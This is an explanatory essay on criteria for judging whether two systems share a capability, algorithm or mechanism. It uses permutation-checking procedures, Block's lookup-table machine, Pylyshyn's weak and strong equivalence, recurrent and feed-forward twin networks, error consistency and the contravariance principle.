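# Criteria for deciding whether two systems implement the same capability

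## What it means to share a capability

A pocket calculator, a schoolchild and a neural network can all add two numbers, so it is natural to say that they share a capability. In the loosest sense, this means that each system reliably gets the task right. In a stronger sense, it means that the systems run the same algorithm, going from input to output through the same sequence of intermediate steps. A third sense, which is stronger still or at least different, is that they have the same kind of mechanism. This means that the organised parts and causal steps that produce the behaviour in each system belong to a single category, where findings about some members hold for the rest.

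Cognitive scientists have asked such questions about brains and computers for decades. The same questions now arise for pairs of artificial neural networks, where researchers can look inside both systems. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding its causes within the network.

If two networks share a mechanism, researchers can study one and apply the results to the other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hope to interpret large language models this way, by studying small ones. When two networks have only their success on the same tests in common, one may fail on different inputs while the other still succeeds.

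### One task, two procedures

A small task makes these claims easier to distinguish. The task is to decide whether a list of n numbers is a permutation of 1 to n, meaning that it contains each of those numbers exactly once. For n = 3, the list [3,1,2] is a permutation and [1,2,2] is not. Sun and Toneva use this task because it has several solutions and is simple enough to write each one into a network by hand.

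One procedure sorts the list and then checks whether slot one holds 1, slot two holds 2, and so on. It sorts [3,1,2] into [1,2,3], which passes, so the answer is yes. The list [1,2,2] is already in order, but slot three holds a 2 instead of a 3, so the answer is no.

Another procedure works without sorting the list. It keeps a row of n boxes, one for each number from 1 to n, ticks the box for each number in the list, and then checks that no box is empty. On [3,1,2] it ticks boxes 3, 1 and 2, which fills every box, so the answer is yes. On [1,2,2] it ticks boxes 1 and 2, and the second 2 changes nothing. Box 3 is still empty, so the answer is no.

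Both procedures are right about every list of n whole numbers. (n entries can fill n boxes only if none repeats.) But they pass through different intermediate states. The lists [1,2,2] and [1,1,2] are still different after sorting, but become indistinguishable in the boxes, because each leaves a tick in boxes 1 and 2 and nothing in box 3. Both procedures answer "no" for both lists, so an observer who sees only the answers can't detect this difference.

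It also matters which lists the observer tries. Sun and Toneva's alternative to sorting looks for repeats, because n entries drawn from n values must use every value if none occurs twice. This repeat-finder agrees with the box procedure as long as all the entries lie between 1 and n. Given [1,2,7], however, the box procedure finds 3 missing and answers no, while the repeat-finder finds no repeat and answers yes. Input-output equivalence, the condition that two systems give the same output for every input, therefore needs a stated range of inputs.

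### Capability as conditional success

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts a long-standing philosophical account of human abilities, according to which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The paper proposes that, roughly, a machine learning model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

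More precisely, for a model to have a capability, there must be some background conditions under which its outputs reliably succeed across the task's questions when being directed at the task is the best explanation of those outputs. These conditions might include a way of wording the prompt and a way of drawing outputs from the model. Harding and Sharadin put "trying" in quotation marks because they mean only that being directed at the task best explains the output. Their behavioural test for "trying" is whether the output changes when someone makes a relevant change to the input and stays the same when the change is irrelevant.

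Suppose a user tells a language model to answer every question with 57, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57. But it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so addition does not explain the output, and the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

The permutation task has its own version of the problem. For n = 10, fewer than one list in two thousand is a permutation, if one draws the entries at random from 1 to 10. A program that answers "no" to everything would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It fails the test for trying, since no change to the list ever moves it. (With yes-or-no answers the relevant changes have to be ones that alter the correct answer; swapping two entries of a permutation alters the list and should leave the "yes" alone.)

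Harding and Sharadin add the conditional because reliable success can be a coincidence. In their invented example, Kevin appears to tell Ming vases from forgeries but is really sorting vases by their condition. He does well only because the forgeries he has met happen to be battered. Their real example is BERT, a language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple syntactic heuristics explained much of its success, and it did worse on sentences that researchers had written to make those heuristics fail. BERT could have had the same score as a system that had worked out which sentences follow from which, without sharing that system's capability.

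Under the conditional, a system that can do a task but usually doesn't also counts as having the capability. For example, training on human feedback makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but on Harding and Sharadin's account it mostly changes how often the model tries, while what would happen if it tried stays the same. For the same reason, they would compare two models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best, provided it is really attempting the task, rather than by giving both the same prompt.

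This definition sets no condition on intermediate steps. The sorter and the box-ticker both change their answer when a 2 replaces the 3 in [3,1,2], both keep it when the request is worded differently, and both are right. Each therefore has the capability, although they use different algorithms. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss this pair of systems, but the conclusion follows from what they say. They accept that someone who had memorised every Ming vase, or who used a shortcut that was right about all of them, could detect forgeries. By that standard, a printed table of the 27 possible lists for n = 3, with an answer beside each, can check permutations too.

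They do give mechanism some role. They allow an evaluator to define success partly by what happens inside the model, for instance by requiring it to represent some property of the input, in which case two systems with different internals might not share the capability. They also grant that behaviour does not always show what an output was directed at, and that finding out may require intervening on the model's internal states. Changing the input cannot distinguish two capabilities that look the same in every condition, such as their example of "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together. These complications do not arise for checking permutations, because success there consists only of giving the right answer.

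More recent definitions from machine learning are simpler and refer only to performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may be due to an ambiguous question or a badly parsed answer. Neither definition includes a condition about trying, so the program that always answers "no" is harder to exclude unless the test items are chosen to rule it out. For the purpose of comparing systems, the important point is that both agree with Harding and Sharadin that a capability is what a system would reliably succeed at if it were set to do it, whatever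 produces the success.

### Task, algorithm and implementation

The usual terms for separating what a system does from how it does it come from research on vision. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, distinguished three levels for explaining any information-processing machine. The level of computational theory covers the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. The level of representation and algorithm covers the form in which the machine holds its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The level of hardware implementation covers how the machine physically holds those representations and carries out those steps.

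A supermarket cash register shows the difference. It adds rather than multiplies because the rules that shoppers accept for a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing) are the rules of addition. That is a fact about the task, so it holds whether the machine uses decimal or binary digits, and gears or transistors. In the permutation task, the goal is "each number from 1 to n exactly once". Sorting and box-ticking are different algorithms for it, and either could run on index cards or in a neural network.

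Marr compared a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed did roughly the same thing, and a silicon chip that an engineer had built to do it. All three, he wrote, are similar at the most general level of description of their function. But he did not think the levels were really independent. The task alone determines the computational theory, which is therefore largely independent of the algorithm and the hardware. The choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware that has to run it, so knowing the hardware can narrow the options that the task leaves open.

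Neural networks fit this scheme slightly awkwardly, because a trained network is more concrete than an algorithm but less concrete than a chip. The same network can run on many different processors, and Harding and Sharadin observe that people seldom make claims about what a model can do on one particular set of them. An earlier version of the scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), has a place for such networks. It has four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm takes the form of particular mechanisms. Researchers who ask whether two networks have the same mechanism are asking about the networks' causal structure at this level, regardless of the hardware.

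### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that training adjusts. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

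Most language models today are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in the input, and an attention head updates the numbers at one position with a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Checking whether a sequence is a permutation requires a mechanism like this, because detecting that the last 2 in [1,2,2] is a repeat takes information about the 2 before it.

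Training begins from random weights, and the program usually shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seed start with different weights and generally end with different ones, even if the finished networks perform equally well.

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that in a neural network, the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on a task, and the mechanism is typically a subset of the network that causes the behaviour. Researchers call that subset a circuit. Calling a collection of attention heads a circuit is therefore a causal claim, which further experiments may overturn.

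The word "feature" is more ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and for the part of the network that represents the property. This ambiguity confuses comparisons, since two networks might represent the same property with quite different parts. It is safer to use "feature" only for the property, which is something about the input or its context that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a particular pattern of activity across many units).

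The two permutation procedures require different features. A network that ticks boxes has to represent facts like "there is a 2 somewhere in the list", while one that sorts has to represent facts like "the second-smallest entry is 2". Both facts are true of [3,1,2], but only the first is true of [2,3,3]. To find out which kind of fact a network relies on, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect, because its answers alone are not enough. One way is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity on another.

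Sun and Toneva built networks whose algorithms were known in advance. They hand-wrote six procedures for lists of ten numbers into transformers, four that sort and two that look for repeats. For each of these transformers, they trained 100 new networks to match its internal steps. The new networks had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads, and all 600 reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. They share one capability by the standard of success, but by the standard of algorithm they fall into six groups, or two if we ask only whether a network sorts. The number of groups depends on the grain, the level of detail at which we describe the procedures.

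Two systems that share an algorithm may still implement it differently. For example, two networks might sort by the same steps and give the same answers, but one uses a single attention head to work out where each entry belongs, while the other has two heads that each do that whole job. Disabling one of these heads would make the first network fail but not the second. Whether this makes them different kinds of mechanism depends on which findings one hopes to transfer between them. A finding about the order of the steps would transfer, but a finding about which parts the network can do without would not.

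## Why identical behaviour does not fix the mechanism

People who infer a shared mechanism from matching answers usually do it in one jump. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. The two systems gave the same output for every input that anyone tried.
2. So they would give the same output for every input in the stated range.
3. Only one algorithm turns those inputs into those outputs, so both systems run it.
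4. Systems that run the same algorithm carry it out through the same organised parts and causal steps, so they share a mechanism.

The opening observation may well be true, and generalising from the tried inputs to all inputs is risky but sometimes correct. Whether the same algorithm means the same parts depends on how finely the parts are described, as with the two networks that sort with one attention head or with two. But the claim that only one algorithm fits the outputs is false, because sorting and box-ticking are different algorithms that give the same outputs. Any function that one program computes can be computed by endlessly many others, since a correct procedure can always be given extra steps that don't change the answer, such as reversing the list before ticking the boxes.

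We could infer from identical outputs that two systems share a mechanism if we also knew that no other mechanism worth considering would produce those outputs. We can't learn this from the outputs themselves, so it has to come from what we know about how such systems arise.

Ordinary descriptions of behaviour often include a claim about its cause. The course material for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* gives an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which a series of arm movements may be a throw if one mental state causes it, and a dance to shake off ants if another does. If "both of them threw" implies something about the cause, then using it to infer a shared mechanism assumes part of the conclusion. The outputs being compared must therefore be things like movements, printed words or numbers, which an observer can compare without knowing what produced them.

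### Tested inputs and all inputs

Two systems can agree on a sample of inputs even if one of them has a very poor mechanism. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looks for key words in what the user types, picks the one that ranks highest on a fixed list, and prints a stock reply for that word. If a sentence contains both "father" and "everybody", the program asks a question about fathers. It fooled people remarkably well in short conversations, but rarely for long if they had set out to explore what it could do.

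*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives an extreme case, a toy system with two binary variables, x and y, that receives a binary input at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are a 1 followed by 0s, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A device that simply plays back a stored copy of this sequence matches the original's outputs on this run. But if every input is 0, the original outputs only 0s, while the device still plays the stored sequence.

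Trying more inputs exposes a fake like this one, but even testing every possible input can miss a difference in mechanism. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. There are only 64 such sequences, and all 30 networks gave the right answer for every one. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of internal units that could carry the answer from one run of a network into another more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four, so the networks differed in causal structure.

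### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met this problem when they began to write computer programs as theories of human thought. A program might solve the same puzzles as a person and still be a bad theory of how the person solves them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1980 paper *Computation and cognition* is a standard statement of the computational view of mind, distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent, or input-output equivalent, if they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

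The reference to basic operations is needed because any step in an algorithm may itself consist of smaller steps. Suppose that two machines sort a list by the same written rule: take out the smallest entry, put it next in line, and repeat. One machine has a circuit that finds the smallest of several numbers in a single operation. The other can only compare two numbers at a time, so for [3,1,2] it has to compare 3 with 1 and then 1 with 2 before it can take out the 1. Although the machines follow the same written rule, they run different algorithms at the level of basic operations, because finding the smallest entry takes the first machine one operation and the second a series of comparisons.

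Pylyshyn called a system's fixed stock of basic operations its functional architecture, and distinguished it from the algorithms the system builds from those operations for a particular occasion. Strong equivalence is judged at the level of the functional architecture, so nobody can apply it without knowing what the basic operations are. An engineer can identify them for a pocket calculator, but for a mind, as LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains, a researcher needs separate evidence that a component of the algorithm is basic. In a trained transformer, a basic operation could be, for example, an attention head's whole update or each multiplication inside it.

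Psychologists have tried to establish strong equivalence using richer kinds of behaviour, such as reaction times. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that this can't be enough. It holds that evidence can decide between rival computational models only if the kinds of state in a model correspond to kinds of brain state, so research into mental procedures has to go together with research into the brain.

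### Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known example of weak equivalence without strong equivalence is a machine that Block imagined. He used it to attack a definition of intelligence based on Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the definition by saying that a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This covers all the questions a judge could have asked, not just the ones the judge happens to ask. He then replaced "disposed to" with "has the capacity to", so that an intelligent system that is paralysed or unwilling to talk still counts.

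Two people can type only a finite number of characters in an hour, so there are only finitely many conversations they could have. Imagine that programmers go through all of them and record on the machine's tape every one in which the second speaker's side is sensible. When the judge types a first remark, the machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the second speaker's reply. When the judge types again, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three remarks so far and prints the next line. It repeats this until the hour is up.

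Block's machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it is intelligent by the improved definition. Block thought this absurd, because the machine only searches a tape of conversations that its programmers chose, and any intelligence its replies show belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

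Block accepts that a system can think without working as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps humans draw inferences directly from sentences in their own language, while Martians first translate the sentences into a logical notation that makes the inferences simpler. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny on that ground that the Martians are intelligent. His psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, requires only that some differences in processing matter.

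A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion about intelligence. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. Comparing the mechanisms doesn't require settling this dispute, because even someone who thinks the machine is intelligent has to grant that it doesn't find its replies as a person does. If the judge asks for 23 + 34, a person may add the units and then the tens, while the machine finds a stored conversation in which the next line is 57.

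An obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge chooses among only a thousand possible remarks at each turn and takes 30 turns. The tape then needs replies for 10^90 different conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block answers that his doctrine concerns what could be the case. The definition he attacks is meant to say what intelligence is, so it should hold for every system we can coherently describe, including ones nobody could build. I see no gap in that answer as an argument about definitions, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that any real system that converses well for an hour must do something cleverer than look up its replies.

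In the permutation task, the size of a device can rule out a lookup table. A table for lists of ten numbers has ten billion entries, and at one binary digit per answer it would fit on a phone. For lists of a hundred numbers it would need 10^200 entries, so any real device that gets those right isn't using a table. But we can't tell the sorter from the box-ticker by size, because both stay small as the lists grow.

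### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues constructed a pair of networks that avoids the objection about size. Each network has four noisy units, which are either on or off and all update together in steps. Because the outputs vary from trial to trial, the two networks are input-output equivalent if they give each output with the same probability.

One network is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. Each of its four units receives the states of the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. An experimenter sets the starting states, then treats unit 1's starting state as the input and its state two updates later as the output.

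The calculation is easier with +1 for "off" and −1 for "on". The values of a group of units multiply to −1 exactly when an odd number of them are on, so a unit working correctly takes the product of its three inputs as its new value. An error multiplies that value by −1. For a unit with reliability p, this noise multiplier is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its average is 2p − 1. The averages for the four units are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70.

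Let the starting values be s1, s2, s3 and s4. After one update, the three units that unit 1 reads have these values:

- unit 2: s1 × s3 × s4 × noise
- unit 3: s1 × s2 × s4 × noise
- unit 4: s1 × s2 × s3 × noise

At the second update, unit 1 multiplies the three together, along with its own noise. The product contains s1 three times and s2, s3 and s4 twice each. Each of these values squared is 1, so the product reduces to s1 times the four noise multipliers. The output is therefore the input times noise, whatever values the other units started with.

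The four noise multipliers are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. This is the strength of the signal from input to output, on a scale where 1 means they always match and 0 means the output carries no information about the input. The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 0.578.

The other network is a feed-forward chain, with no loops. Unit 1 takes no input from other units and behaves like a fair coin after the experimenter has set its starting state. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2 and unit 4 copies unit 3, each with a reliability of about 0.697. The output is the state of unit 3 after two updates, when the input has been copied twice. Each copy has a signal strength of 2 × 0.697 − 1 = 0.394, so two copies give 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. He and colleagues chose the reliability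 to get exactly this result. A direct calculation agrees, since the output matches the input if both copies are right (0.697 squared, or 0.486) or both are wrong (0.303 squared, or 0.092), which again adds up to 0.578.

An experimenter who sees only these inputs and outputs can't tell the two networks apart by running more trials. Each trial changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. For both networks, the output matches the input with probability 0.578 and differs from it with probability 0.422, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. If the networks had differed even slightly, at 0.578 and 0.579 for instance, enough trials could have distinguished them. Removing the noise wouldn't help, because with perfectly reliable units both networks would return the input every time.

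### What one internal recording adds

The networks differ at unit 2 after the first update. In the chain, unit 2 is a copy of unit 1, while in the recurrent network it depends on units 1, 3 and 4. If units 3 and 4 start in the same state, their effects cancel, and unit 2 tends to match unit 1 in both networks. If they start in different states, unit 2 still tends to match unit 1 in the chain but tends to take the opposite value in the recurrent network.

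He and colleagues assumed a sensor that misreads one time in ten and an experimenter who uses all 16 starting states equally often. When units 3 and 4 differ, the sensor shows a match between units 1 and 2 with probability 0.26 in the recurrent network and 0.66 in the chain. When units 3 and 4 agree, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.66. If the system is the recurrent network, the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour grows by about 0.172 per trial on average. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching them takes about 17 trials (3.0 divided by 0.172), though individual runs will take more or fewer. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

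Nearly all of this evidence comes from the starting states in which units 3 and 4 differ. With the same sensor on the same unit, an experimenter would need about nine trials using only those states and about 190 using only the others. Ma and Kanai (2026) argue more generally in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that a single trajectory of states does not determine what a system is computing. They describe a mechanism as an organised space of possible trajectories. Observing a system's internal states is therefore useful mainly when the experimenter can also vary them.

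### Other delays and the unfolding argument

The two networks match only at a delay of two updates. After one update, unit 1 of the recurrent network depends on units 2, 3 and 4 and not on its own starting state, while the chain's output, unit 2, is a copy of its unit 1. For some starting states, the probability of a given output then differs by 0.477 between the two networks. After three updates, with unit 4 as the chain's output, the largest difference is 0.074. An experimenter could therefore tell the networks apart from their inputs and outputs alone, by reading the output earlier or later.

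A more general construction removes that way out for any period chosen in advance. It replaces the loop in Kanai and Ma's toy system with a separate x and y for every time step, each wired to the ones before it, so the loop becomes a row of parts that each run once. For every input sequence up to the chosen length, this unfolded circuit produces the same outputs as the original at every step. The circuit needs only 42 parts for 20 steps, while a lookup table would have to cover more than a million input sequences. He et al. prove a similar result for noisy networks. For any network of n units and any number of updates T, a feed-forward network of n × (T + 1) units gives the same probabilities after T updates.

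Doerig and colleagues used this construction in 2019 to argue against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. Philosophers now call this the unfolding argument. One such theory, integrated information theory, uses a quantity that roughly measures how much influence over its own states a system loses when one cuts it into parts in the least damaging way. For the recurrent network of parity units, the quantity is 0.28 bits. For the chain it is zero, because unit 1 has no incoming connections, so cutting them changes nothing. If behaviour is the only evidence, no experiment at the matching delay can support one value over the other.

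He and colleagues accept that much, but they deny that it makes the two kinds of system impossible to tell apart. The versions of the toy system can also be told apart. In the original, one physical part stores y throughout, and an experimenter who holds that part at 0 makes every later output 0. In the unfolded circuit, no single part stores y throughout, so the experimenter would have to hold a series of parts at 0 to get the same effect. The lookup table may have no part to hold at 0, since a table of outputs doesn't need to store y.

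## When matching behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism

Matching answers can make it more likely, though not certain, that two systems share a mechanism. The evidence is stronger when systems with other mechanisms would be less likely to match. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, take this rule from the philosopher Ronald Giere, whose example is the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick had a model of the molecule and an X-ray photograph showing a particular pattern of spots. Scientists knew enough about such photographs to judge that a molecule like the model would very likely produce this pattern and that a molecule unlike it probably wouldn't, so the photograph was good evidence for the model.

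### The rule in numbers

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that before a test we think there is a 0.3 probability that two systems share a mechanism, which leaves 0.7 for all the rival possibilities. Suppose also that systems with a shared mechanism would certainly match on the test. If rivals would match 90 per cent of the time, the probability after a match is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32.

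The match has taught us almost nothing. If rivals would match only 5 per cent of the time, the probability is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.90.

The starting probability still matters. If it had been 0.01, the same demanding test would have raised it only to 0.17.

Several easy matches can add up to good evidence, but only if they are independent. Ten independent tests, each of which rivals pass 90 per cent of the time, could raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.3 to 0.55. But if the rival that passes one test passes them all, the other nine add nothing. The 5 per cent figure can be misleading in a similar way, because it is an average over rivals. If one rival in twenty always matches and the others never do, a match eliminates the others, but repeating the same test cannot eliminate the one that remains.

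In the permutation task, the box-ticker is certain to match the sorter on lists within the stated range, so a match there doesn't change the probability that a system shares the sorter's mechanism. An experimenter needs to test a behaviour on which the two would differ.

### Shared mistakes

Mistakes are often more revealing than correct answers, because different mechanisms tend to fail in different ways. Suppose the sorter and the box-ticker each develop a fault that skips their last check, so for n = 3 the sorter doesn't check slot three and the box-ticker doesn't check box 3. The sorter now wrongly accepts [1,2,2], because slots one and two hold the right numbers, but it still rejects [1,1,2], because slot two holds a 1. The box-ticker accepts both lists, because it ticks boxes 1 and 2 for each. If a faulty machine accepts [1,1,2], that is evidence that it isn't a sorter with this fault.

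Two accurate systems will agree on most items whatever their mechanisms, so counting agreements is misleading. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this when they compare image-recognition networks with people, trial by trial. Their measure, error consistency, uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

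Here, two systems agree on an item when both get it right or both get it wrong. Independent systems would have a kappa of 0 on average, and systems that always succeed and fail together would have a kappa of 1.

Suppose two systems are each right about 90 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right about 81 items (0.9 × 0.9) and both to be wrong about one (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82 per cent. If they instead agree on 92 items, they share six of their ten errors, compared with the one expected by chance, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

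A kappa this high is unlikely to be luck. Over 160 trials, the kappa of two independent systems with this accuracy would typically differ from zero by only about 0.08. But a high kappa may simply mean that some items are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 items are so easy that neither system ever fails, and on the other 20 each system is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are again 90 per cent accurate. They agree on the 80 easy items and on about 10 of the hard ones, which gives a kappa of 0.44 without any similarity in how they work. Before treating 0.56 as evidence of a shared mechanism, we would want to know the kappa on the same items for systems that we know work differently.

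(Kappa also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Two networks that both misclassify a picture of a cat count as agreeing, even if one calls it a dog and the other a teapot.)

### Response times as problems grow

Pylyshyn wanted evidence that a program and a person use the same algorithm, and one source of evidence is how long each takes. Two systems are complexity-equivalent if the resources they use, such as time or memory, grow in the same way as problems get larger or harder. The pattern of growth matters more than the speed, because a faster processor would speed up any algorithm.

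A sorter that repeatedly finds the smallest remaining entry by comparing two numbers at a time makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for a list of n numbers. The box-ticker makes n ticks and then n checks. A repeat-finder that compares every pair of entries also makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons if it finds no repeat.

| Length of list | Sorter: comparisons | Box-ticker: ticks and checks | Repeat-finder: comparisons if nothing repeats |
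|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 | 40 | 190 |
| 40 | 780 | 80 | 780 |

Doubling the length of the list doubles the box-ticker's work but roughly quadruples the sorter's, so timing can distinguish these two even though they give the same answers. Timing doesn't distinguish the sorter from the repeat-finder on lists without repeats, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to keep the length fixed and vary the contents. If a list of ten begins with two 4s, a repeat-finder that stops at the first repeat needs one comparison, while the sorter still needs 45. Systems with the same algorithm and the same basic operations should therefore be complexity-equivalent, but systems with different algorithms can be too.

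Response times are less useful for a transformer that answers immediately. It runs every layer on every input, so two lists of the same length take about the same time even if one is harder. If a language model writes out its reasoning first, the length of that reasoning can vary with the problem, which makes it more like a response time.

### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs that separate rivals

A language model may do well on a published test because its training data included the same or similar questions, or because it relies on superficial patterns, as BERT did. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend new test items, with controls that rule out these explanations. Success on inputs unlike any in the training data is better evidence of a general mechanism, because memorising answers or relying on superficial patterns would probably fail there.

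Experiments on grammar show how to choose inputs that distinguish between two mechanisms. In English a verb agrees with its subject, but a model could often get the verb right by making it agree with the nearest noun. Both rules give "are" after "The keys", so that phrase can't distinguish between them. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, the model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The subject rule still gives "are", while the nearest-noun rule gives "is".

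A model could also choose "are" in that sentence by making the verb agree with the first noun. "Behind the doors, the cabinet with the keys" separates the subject rule from the other two. The first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, but the subject is singular, so only the subject rule gives "is". One such sentence can be better evidence of which rule a model uses than thousands on which all the rules agree.

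Experimenters can also control what a model sees in training. Millière and Buckner report that Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs are next to each other. The models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two. They couldn't have memorised this from examples, which makes the result hard to explain without some sensitivity to sentence structure. But several mechanisms could be sensitive to the same structure, so the result doesn't show that the models find the subject in the way an English speaker does.

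### The contravariance principle

As a task gets harder, fewer mechanisms can solve it, so any two that do are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. For example, far fewer mechanisms can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

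They therefore advise against the usual practice of studying a simplified task first. Many dissimilar networks may solve the simple task, in which case a match between one of them and a brain is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If the task has to be simple, they suggest limiting the size of the network as another way to reduce the number of possible solutions.

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and adding requirements indeed can't increase the number of solutions, but the solutions that remain needn't be similar. Suppose we make the permutation task harder by also asking for the entries in ascending order. The sorter can do this, while the box-ticker can't, because [1,2,2] and [1,1,2] leave the same ticks but need different outputs. However, a machine that counts the entries for each box instead of ticking it can print the right number of 1s, 2s and 3s without comparing any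 two entries, so the harder task still doesn't single out comparison-based sorting.

Cao and Yamins argue that when two systems both solve a challenging task, we should take seriously the possibility that they are deeply similar. They don't claim that any task has only one solution, and they accept that two biological systems may be alike for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as a shared evolutionary history that limited what could develop.

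Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical version for neural networks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a single linear formula, plus a constant, converts the first network's activations at that layer into the second's for every input. In strong alignment, units match one to one, apart from differences in scale. They measure a task's difficulty for a layer by the fewest units whose nonlinear effects it needs to solve the task.

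One theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Under its conditions, the proportion of units in the earlier layer that match one to one is at least the number of units the task requires divided by the number in the layer. For a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80 per cent match if the task requires 80 units, but only 5 per cent if it requires five. The proof relies on the bend in each unit's response, such as the point below which a unit outputs zero. A linear formula can't remove a bend, so if the networks are still aligned after the bends, the bends must correspond.

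A further theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, provided that the networks have no redundant units and their weights don't fall in a vanishingly small set of exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi infer that similar solutions in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable for hard enough tasks. They leave to future work whether real networks and brains are free of redundancy, and whether learning avoids the exceptions. The assumption of no redundancy is demanding, because many trained networks are much larger than their tasks require. The theorem also requires more than matching answers, because two networks can answer yes to the same lists and still not be weakly aligned at the final layer if the strengths of their outputs vary in quite different ways.

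A limit on energy use, as well as difficulty, can affect which solution a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, discuss a task in which a network labels four points in three-dimensional space. The coordinates x and y determine the right label only in combination, while z determines it alone. The gap between the two values of z may be large or small. A small network tends to use z, with two units, when the gap is large, and x and y together, with one unit for each point, when the gap is small. Both solutions label all four points correctly. The original explanation was that the network ends up with whichever solution it can learn faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that a limit on the network's energy use would have the same effect, since which solution uses less energy depends on the size of the gap.

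### Vision networks and the brain

The contravariance principle was partly an attempt to explain results from the 2010s. Researchers had trained networks to recognise objects in photographs, then compared the networks' hidden layers with recordings from the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Weighted sums of a network's units predicted the neurons' responses better than earlier models did, even though the networks were not trained on brain data. Early layers best predicted early visual areas, and later layers best predicted later ones.

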